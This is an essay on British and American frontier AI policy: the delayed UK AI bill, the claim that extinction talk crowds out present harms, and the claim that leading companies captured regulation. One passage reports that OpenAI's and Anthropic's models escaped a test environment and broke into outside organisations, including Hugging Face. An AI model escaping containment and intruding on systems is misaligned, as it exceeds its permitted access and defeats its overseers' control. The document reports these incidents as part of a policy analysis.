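### The law that Britain did not pass

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful AI models. After Labour won the election, the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Some 20 months later, *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), an opinion article in Computer Weekly, noted that there had been no bill and no consultation.

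In February 2025 Kyle said he would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory and was confident that Trump would not object. That June the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported, in *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, that ministers had postponed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle now proposed a broader law that would also cover copyright, which the government was fighting over with musicians and other artists.

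Public opinion does not explain the delay. In a survey that Mediafax cited, 88 per cent of British people wanted the government to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks, although people answering a survey don't have to give up any investment.

Even the narrow bill would have disappointed some campaigners. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about systems like ChatGPT.

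Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no sign of a government bill under him either. By then, pressure for one had grown. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three organisations. A parliamentary letter, published by UK Parliament, asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

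On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The body would regulate the whole AI supply chain, well beyond the frontier models that the summit covered.

Six days earlier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would prohibit any system that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities or make them ineffective. This wording is close to a legal definition of loss of control. An earlier ControlAI briefing for parliamentarians had proposed licensing developers and mentioned "extinction level risks".

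More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's ban and seek a treaty. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from backbenchers rarely become law in any case. The government also rejected proposals from the House of Lords for powers to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office said Britain could not "simply turn AI off" because people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere. It is reasonable not to rely on a British switch for that reason, but this is a weak argument against having one for data centres in Britain.

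*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IT Pro that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

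The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, contained the most detailed proposal. MPs from three parties identified ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of any statutory power to examine models. Companies had told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but each company set its own safety thresholds and judged whether it had met them. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee called for a law in the next session of Parliament and a regulator that could pause dangerous training or forbid a release. The regulator would be separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

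Burnham gave the government's position on 30 November. A cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. AISI had also written to him about AI systems that build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's conclusion that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". AISI was highly uncertain but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

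In response, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wanted countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems, that developers must report dangers, that independent experts must be able to check their work and that the technology must serve the public. He announced no bill on frontier AI. 10 Downing Street said he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

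Loss of control was back near the top of the British agenda. Recent incidents and the institute's warning explain this better than the summits, which had focused on other subjects for two years.

### Lasting expertise or voluntary promises

Supporters of the summit point to the institute. Cavanaugh and Singer argue that the institute made Britain a leader in international discussions of AI and gave it useful access to models that other countries did not get. Cavanaugh was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which the network funded, so his sympathy is to be expected. But Shearer and Davies, who criticise Labour for deferring to technology companies, also call the institute an "object lesson" in how quickly a government can acquire expertise.

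Burnham's change of mind is good evidence that the expertise matters. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the Financial Times thought AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. Four months later he was quoting the institute's letter to MPs. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions probably influenced him too, and nobody can say how much he would have done without it. But he had advice from his own officials, while Sunak in May 2023 had relied much more on scientists and company heads.

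It is less certain how much of this the summit caused. Ministers had funded the taskforce before Sunak announced any summit, so Britain would probably have had some testing body anyway. The summit gave the institute public promises of cooperation from the companies and made it prominent enough that closing it would have been awkward. Both probably helped it survive the change of government, though the public evidence can't prove it.

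Critics argue that Bletchley replaced regulation with promises. The AI Now Institute complains that the vast majority of work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry, and that the British and American institutes developed testing standards with companies such as Anthropic. Shearer and Davies worry that AISI could end up providing "free services (and free PR)" to the companies it tests.

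The summit's arrangements are voluntary, as its critics say, but they replaced a law only if one would otherwise have passed. The government's white paper of March 2023 proposed no new law on frontier models, so the summit did not displace one. Labour first planned to make the voluntary tests a legal duty, which suggests that the promises could have been a step towards regulation. Ministers abandoned that plan in 2025 because they worried about Trump's reaction and about losing investment, and they would have had both worries without the summit.

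A milder version of the criticism, that the institute gives ministers something to mention when people ask for rules, is harder to answer. In September 2026 the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that Britain had "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. That may well be true, but when Anthropic reportedly kept its new model from the institute that month, the institute's funding did not give ministers the power to demand access.

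## The distraction argument: does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

The people who objected to the Bletchley summit's narrow scope had a wider complaint, which others were also making in Washington. They thought talk of extinction does damage even when everyone behind it is sincere, because officials who are busy with a future catastrophe neglect people whom AI already harms. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

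1. Policymakers have little attention to give to AI.
2. From 2023, existential risk took up a large share of that attention.
3. As a result, people went without protections against present harms that they would otherwise have had.
4. Those harms deserved priority.

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, and other AI ethicists said the safety movement had drawn attention away from racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and models that scrape artists' work without paying them. "The conversation is just hijacked," Gebru told the Washington Post. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave similar examples to Politico in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and feared that Congress would adopt "fundamentally inappropriate" policies.

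In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the story of a superintelligent machine "a very dangerous distraction" at a time when governments were still working out how to regulate AI. She also thought the story encouraged people to hold AI accountable instead of the companies that build it.

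Suresh Venkatasubramanian gave the best reason to think that attention is scarce when he told Politico that Congress had shown very little patience for technology, so "we get one shot" before it moves on. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a worry that starts with a few prominent scientists can soon occupy everybody.

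Legislators' time is limited, but the time they gave to extinction need not have come from other AI problems. A senator frightened by ChatGPT might have held a hearing on AI in a week when he would otherwise have held one on farm subsidies.

"Attention" can also mean public concern, media coverage or time in a legislature, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, voters may worry mainly about their jobs while ministers discuss pathogens.

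### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

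Three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. All four groups then rated various harms. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

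| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks the effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm, by about 7 per cent of the scale, but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In Study 3, people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read about existential risk.

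The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, but all its participants were American, while half of those in Study 2 were British, so it can't rule out a small effect on British readers.

The study's title therefore slightly overstates its results, and some readers have gone further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

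A survey experiment can't test what happens in a legislature. Participants could rate one harm higher without rating another lower, but time a committee spends on bioweapons can't also be spent on hiring software. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of briefings, grants and fellowships. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as still open.

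Extinction also seems to be a weak message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health. They wrote that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. They work for campaign and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, and so have a practical interest in knowing which messages succeed. If warnings about extinction struggle to hold people's attention, they are unlikely to have driven out other worries.

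### News, searches and money

There is less evidence about media coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines that linked alarmist coverage of AI to existential themes, so the news may well have been tilted toward those themes. Shazeda Ahmed observed that about a fifth of the people on TIME's lists of influential people in AI came from the safety field. That seems a large share for a small community, but about four-fifths of the people listed came from elsewhere.

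Google searches are a rough substitute for press coverage, since they record what people look up. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites search data in which interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after the spring of 2023. (One of its seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) In a simple statistical model of such data, more interest in existential risk went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, and fewer for copyright, though copyright searches were still more common after that spring than before it. Most other topics showed no clear effect. The model can't fully separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which made people more curious about AI in general.

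Funding is easier to measure. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, nearly four times the earlier annual amount. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say over how many years they would give it.

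Funding for AI ethics did not disappear in 2023. However, foundations take months to decide on a grant, so the August awards may partly reflect decisions made before the panic.

The same figures help explain why the critics felt crowded out. The 2023 grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People come to about $3.3 million. That April, Open Philanthropy gave RAND one grant of $5.5 million. A Senate office looking for free expertise was therefore more likely to meet someone from the better-funded side, even though the other side had lost nothing. The complaint about unequal funding is fair, but it would be just as fair if attention to present harms had doubled, so it does not show that concern about extinction reduced that attention.

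### Legislative time

Existential risk took a large share of the British government's attention in 2023. At Bletchley, only one of the four roundtables on risk covered effects on society. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* defends this choice by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss to others. The comparison is reasonable for one summit, but it does less to explain why the prime minister held no comparable event for harms that were already happening.

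Parliament was harder to persuade. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

Congress still focused mostly on present harms. Between June and November 2023, members of both parties introduced bills on at least seven subjects: liability for AI content, privacy technology, workers' rights, labels for AI content, election interference, deepfakes, and transparency. The most prominent proposal on the extinction-risk side was the plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to license advanced AI. The executive order issued that October covered both kinds of harm.

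Counting bills is a crude method, because a member can introduce one with little effort and never pursue it. A closed meeting with the majority leader may matter more than all seven bills. Hours of committee hearings, sorted by type of harm, would be a better measure of Venkatasubramanian's "one shot". But if concern about extinction had taken over the agenda, there should be some evidence of it in the bills, and there is very little.

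In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047. That bill would have required the developers of the largest models to document their precautions against catastrophe and submit them for review. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that one of his reasons was that a law about the biggest models would overlook smaller, specialised ones that might do as much harm. This is close to the critics' argument, and it helped defeat a bill about catastrophic risk. California passed a weaker law on that subject, SB 53, a year later.

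### Were any protections lost?

To show that talk of extinction left people less protected, critics would need to name a rule that officials dropped, weakened or delayed because of it. The AI Now Institute came closest to making this claim in 2025, when it wrote that existential worries "often eclipsed" material harms in policy fights and moved attention away from both new rules and the enforcement of existing law. It cited Kamala Harris's speech in London and a Politico article about Rishi Sunak's advisers. Both are good evidence of what people were discussing, but neither identifies such a rule.

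Opposition from industry and politicians better explains the lack of rules. In the same account, the AI Now Institute writes that technology companies stopped supporting regulation as politics turned against it, and that the second Trump administration then attacked regulation of every kind. Large parts of the industry had already fought SB 1047, although it applied only to a narrow class of advanced models. Members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill could hurt California's economy. Those who feared extinction were losing to the same opponents as those who feared biased software, and for the same reasons. Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law for years before ChatGPT, when hardly any of its members talked about rogue AI.

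The closest thing to a documented loss is the British institute's work on bias, which ministers promised in 2023 and ruled out in 2025. But a wish to please Donald Trump may explain that decision as well as worry about extinction does. Ministers also created the institute because of alarm about frontier AI, so without that alarm there would probably have been no institute to study bias for the 15 months that it did.

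The claim that attention to extinction has led to the loss of protections against present harms is unproven, and the American evidence mostly goes against it. That attention could still displace other work. An official who spends a year learning to test whether AI models can help people make bioweapons doesn't spend it learning to investigate the software landlords use. This kind of loss is hard to detect because nobody records the investigations that never began.

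### Shared causes and different remedies

Defenders of the network reply that the two kinds of harm are closely related. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy told the Washington Post that racist algorithms deserve a robust response, and that they share a root with the larger dangers because both involve AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. His explanation fits one of Gebru's examples quite well. A bank that trains a mortgage model on past decisions may want only to predict who will repay, but get a model that repeats old discrimination.

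It does not fit her other example. A company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them gets the product it wanted. The company's decision harms the artists, and a model that did exactly what the company intended would not help them. The same is true when a government uses accurate facial recognition to track its opponents.

Some remedies address both present harms and extinction risk. An article in TIME argued for independent audits of AI companies on the grounds that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could later catch systems that undermine human control. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes Gebru and three colleagues' reply to the pause letter. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype"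 overshadowed them.

The critics answer that problems with the same cause may still need different remedies. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru and her colleagues asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Raji's example of an inappropriate policy was licensing, which she thought would entrench the leading companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* is sceptical of the distraction argument overall but concedes that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might prioritise cleaning up the training data, while someone worried about extinction might expect that to achieve nothing.

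The critics are right about this, as the rules that governments wrote show. The facial-recognition software behind Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit needed a tiny fraction of the computation that triggered reporting under Biden's order, so the rule would not have covered it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the reports were about dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Williams needed a rule about what counts as grounds for an arrest. Audits have the same limitation, since an auditor finds bias only if asked to test for it.

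A writer in Undark suspected that measures against extinction would also be cheap: white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, a "pittance" compared with the cost of undoing AI's effects on labour, inequality and the environment. Much of what followed Bletchley fits that description, but the licences, pause or ban that some people wanted would have cost the companies a great deal.

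A few writers have tried to show that policymakers need not choose between the two concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. On this view, some work on present harms also reduces the chance of extinction. This is a sensible reason for each side to support parts of the other's programme, but a minister with time for only one bill would still have to choose which to introduce.

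### Which harms deserve priority

Officials know that present harms exist and can check whether a remedy works, which gives these harms a clear advantage in the competition for policy attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk should not be dismissed entirely, but questions the tendency of wealthy groups in the global North to treat it as the most important risk. Kenya and other places had misinformation wars before large language models existed, and the article expects the immediate effects of such disruption to matter much more in the global South.

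The ranking still depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that there is no existential threat "or any evidence for one". If he is right, time spent on it is wasted, whether or not it displaces anything useful. Joseph Carlsmith puts the chance of disaster by 2070 above 10 per cent. If that is right, a government would be making a serious mistake by waiting until it had dealt with biased software. The two men could therefore agree on how much press coverage, funding and legislation each issue receives and still disagree about what Parliament should do.

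## The capture argument: did the leading AI companies benefit?

Some critics of the warnings about extinction also asked who profits from them. Marc Andreessen (2023), whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI start-ups, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that big technology companies encouraged fear of AI because regulation would shield them from competition. He wrote that they would make more money if the rules created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

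The capture argument explains the events of 2023 only if OpenAI and the other leading companies sought rules on frontier AI that would hurt their rivals more than themselves. The network must also have proposed the same rules, and governments must have adopted them because the companies wanted them.

### Capture and shared interest

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971, writing that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He advised researchers to work out a rule's real purpose from who gained and who lost by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this shortcut because every regulation makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

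Their own definition is stricter. Capture happens when regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest is, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of the move. If a city requires smoke alarms, the companies that make them will profit and may well have lobbied for the rule, but this isn't capture, because residents gain too.

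Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry has made the rule worse, but the rule still does more good than harm. They suspect weak capture is fairly common, which is a reason to repair rules rather than abolish them.

The hardest part of showing capture is defining the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could take it from the laws Congress has already passed, but in 2023 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Andreessen and Deborah Raji could both complain of capture, but they disagreed about what a government free of it should do. Andreessen thought the public would gain most if companies built AI quickly with little interference. Raji, who also feared that regulation would entrench the largest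 companies, wanted rules against bias and misinformation.

The conditions for capture existed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, lists these conditions as rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and concentrated resources. British officials had little expertise of their own in 2023, and the company heads had excellent access to Rishi Sunak. This shows that capture was possible, but not that it happened.

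### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen took his account of the politics from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, many already knew quite a bit, and some people in the affected industries feared he would get rid of costly rules.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they object to drinking, and this gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the laws because they make more money when competing bars are closed. The two groups need not cooperate or even like each other. Regulators are content because a uniform closing time is easy to enforce. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called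 the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Andreessen retold the story as one about Prohibition. According to Fortune (2023), he repeated the comparison on a podcast that his firm sponsored. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, which would include most of the network, and the bootleggers are company heads who expect to profit from the rules.

The model is useful because it lets people discuss the companies' motives without accusing everyone else of lying. But it can't show whether the Baptists are right, since Sunday drinking may do great harm whoever profits from closing the bars. The model also leaves out the bar owner, who has a financial reason to oppose the law. Andreessen's firm, a16z, is in roughly that position, since it invests in companies that hope to compete with the leaders. Its *The Precautionary Empire* says the firm built its political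 programme to give new companies a chance to compete. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), question the sincerity of companies whose complaints about capture seem to serve their own interests, and cite Andreessen as an example.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a less conspiratorial process. Baptists who meet officials repeatedly can make their description of a problem seem like the natural one, especially when the technology is new and officials know little about it. Policy then moves towards controls, and industry lobbyists shape the resulting rules in their own favour. This account fits the network better than Andreessen's, because the network supplied much of the vocabulary of the Bletchley summit without any company having to ask.

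### Whom would a licence hurt?

The dispute over rivals was mostly about licensing. In 2023 Sam Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing scheme. Jeff Alstott, Jason Matheny and Paul Scharre, whose employers all received money from Open Philanthropy, also supported the idea, so the positions of the companies and the network overlapped. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Raji said that only some companies would be able to comply, and that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would instead favour start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems.

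They were partly describing different rules. Suppose complying with a rule costs any developer $5 million a year. One version requires every developer to obtain a licence, while the other imposes a duty only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in Illinois. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue for four imaginary companies.

| Company | Annual revenue | Licence for every developer | Duty above $500 million |
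|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | 50% | nothing |
| Established smaller firm | $200 million | 2.5% | nothing |
| New challenger | $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Market leader | $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

The universal licence would greatly favour the market leader, because it would take half the start-up's income but only a little over two hours of the leader's sales. The duty with a threshold works as Levine said for the two smaller companies, which pay nothing. But the challenger, which is the leader's most serious competitor, still pays about 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the leader does.

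Biden's order set its threshold by computing power rather than revenue, so it could apply to a young company that had sold almost nothing but was training an enormous model. $5 million would be a small expense for such a company. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs", and $5 million is 0.5 per cent of $1 billion.

The wait for a licence may matter more than the fee. A licensing office can refuse an application or take six months to decide. During those months, a market leader can keep earning from a model it has already licensed, while a challenger may have only its investors' money. Licensing could also hurt start-ups that build on free, open-source models. Such a start-up may never need a licence itself, but it loses its supplier if officials stop the model's maker from releasing it.

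Raji therefore had a strong case against a broad licence and a weaker one against a reporting duty for the largest developers. Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing because, he wrote, it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic would probably have been one of the winners, so his objection suggests that the leading companies were not united behind a cartel.

### What the companies supported and opposed

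Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute notes that fifteen months later his company, OpenAI, was lobbying against California's SB 1047, which the institute considers a minor safety provision. An OpenAI executive said the bill might slow progress. The bill applied only to the largest models, so it would have spared most start-ups.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits poorly with Andreessen's theory. If the company wanted costly duties on frontier AI to keep rivals out, it should have welcomed a bill that imposed some. OpenAI may have wanted only rules that would burden others more, and SB 1047 was too narrow for that. Another explanation, which the AI Now Institute prefers, is that a company gives up nothing by supporting regulation until somebody writes a bill.

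Anthropic was less consistent than either story predicts. It first opposed SB 1047, but in August 2024 Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute calls this waffling, though legislators had amended the bill between the two statements. Anthropic would probably have endorsed the bill more enthusiastically if it had been trying to use the state against its competitors.

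SB 1047 is a better example of possible capture in the opposite direction, where an industry weakens or blocks a rule. The industry's campaign against the bill, followed by Newsom's veto, comes close to meeting two of Carpenter and Moss's three conditions. But Newsom also gave reasons of his own, and anyone who thinks the bill was bad will deny that the public lost anything.

In the spring of 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, was gaining support. According to the AI Now Institute, it would have let a company certify its own model as safe and then use the certificate as a defence if sued over harm. If that description is right, the companies would have been better off with this rule than with no rule, because without it they could lose in court. Carpenter and Moss would call that strong capture if the companies had intended and caused it.

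By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported some state and national rules. Their reasons are hard to separate, because a national law can also override state laws, which the industry had long requested. Leicht's *The Flood* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into a federal law that is easier to enforce, and would give the federal testing centre more money. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development.

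A company could support that bargain because it wants safer models, dislikes obeying many different state laws, or both. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft and called it an example of industry capture. Leicht, who liked it, thought the gains for safety were real. If he is right and the industry pushed for the override at the public's expense, this would be weak capture at most.

The last part of Andreessen's argument, that governments adopted the rules because the companies wanted them, has the least support. Neither Congress nor Biden's order created a licence, and the evidence suggests that RAND and the White House influenced the order's drafting more than OpenAI did. Britain passed no law on frontier AI. Leicht does describe American policy in 2026 as "a licensing regime by executive fiat", but says it is harsh at some times and absent at others. A licence that lapses whenever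 politicians lose interest would give an established company little protection.

### What policy experts said about industry influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States, to find out how companies influence policy and what capture would look like. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank leaders and grantmakers. At the time, none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

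Most did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies already had. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against their competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One was the economist who pointed to the cost of training. The other said that AI developers weren't trying to build barriers to competition because they hadn't yet managed to make money from their products. That reason is less convincing now, since by 2026 Leicht was writing about trillion-dollar companies and employees who would soon become rich when their employers went public.

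A former congressional staffer gave a more plausible version of the classic charge, which is that large companies might want the law to require what they already do. They would avoid new compliance costs while their competitors had to catch up. The leading companies could benefit in this way if a later law copied the safety policies they published before Bletchley.

The experts named these channels of influence most often:

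| Channel | Interviews | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for laboratories, posts and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials seeking the company of a "cool tech CEO" |
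| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events held jointly with news outlets |

Most of the agenda-setting the experts described had nothing to do with extinction. Companies warned officials about China, said that safety rules would harm innovation, or promoted their own voluntary standards as the model for regulation. According to one interviewee, executives who opposed regulation said that people who really understood the technology weren't afraid of it. The experts mostly saw companies using reassurance to avoid regulation, though they may have missed attempts to use fear to obtain it.

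One of the study's cases shows that small companies can also try to shape rules in their favour. Cédric O, a former senior French official whom Wei and colleagues describe as known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded Mistral, a French start-up challenging the American leaders. He then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

The former staffer also thought that giving congressional offices more technical experts makes them somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The comment was about industry-funded staff, but if the effect comes from the expertise itself, Horizon's fellows may have made senators less likely to support drastic rules, the opposite of what critics expected.

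The study used a small, non-random sample and covered harmful influence only by companies, not by foundations. Kevin Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had received millions from Open Philanthropy, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. A researcher who wants strict AI rules has some reason to prefer finding that companies want weak ones. But the interviewees had varied views, and the fight over SB 1047 later that year went much as most of them had feared.

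The experts also described something very close to Yandle's model. The former staffer said that companies can support academics who already agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view". In Yandle's terms, this is like a bootlegger giving money to a Baptist church whose sermons may be entirely sincere. The same concern applies to researchers who study AI's present harms. At a leading conference on fairness in AI, one ethics researcher asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

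### Money in Washington and the 2026 elections

According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, when the capture argument began, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Some companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, and one spent $25 million on advertisements about the technology's benefits.

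In December 2023, a16z announced that it would use campaign money to support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who threatened America's "advanced technological future". One of the experts told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The announcement could therefore influence candidates even if they neither received nor lost a donation.

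By the 2026 elections, supporters of regulation had an organised political operation too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was connected to a network of political action committees called Public First. Anthropic also decided to put money into politics, and found only a few established groups with credible political operatives. When Trahan published her draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against her, including one that showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. According to Leicht, the advertisements hardly discussed AI safety, and linked the override of state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

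In the same period, Leicht writes, heavy spending by industry had led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Meta also spent far more on lobbying in 2025 than Anthropic and OpenAI together, although some of that lobbying may have been on other subjects. The industry is divided over regulation. Anthropic and a16z both expect to earn money from AI, but Anthropic paid to support regulation and a16z paid to resist it.

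Leicht expects a far larger sum to arrive soon, because employees of the leading AI companies will be able to sell their shares and many of them care deeply about safety. He worries that the money will go to a few groups that use the same tactics, and would like donors to support a wider range of organisations. A more basic problem is that donors who keep some of their shares will have the same kind of conflict of interest that Moskovitz had with his stake in Anthropic.

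### Did the network serve the companies?

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the group that drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, thinks the network became subservient to the AI companies. Unlike Andreessen, who says the companies use frightened people to obtain regulation, Miotti thinks those people were right to be frightened but grew too close to the companies to demand that they stop.

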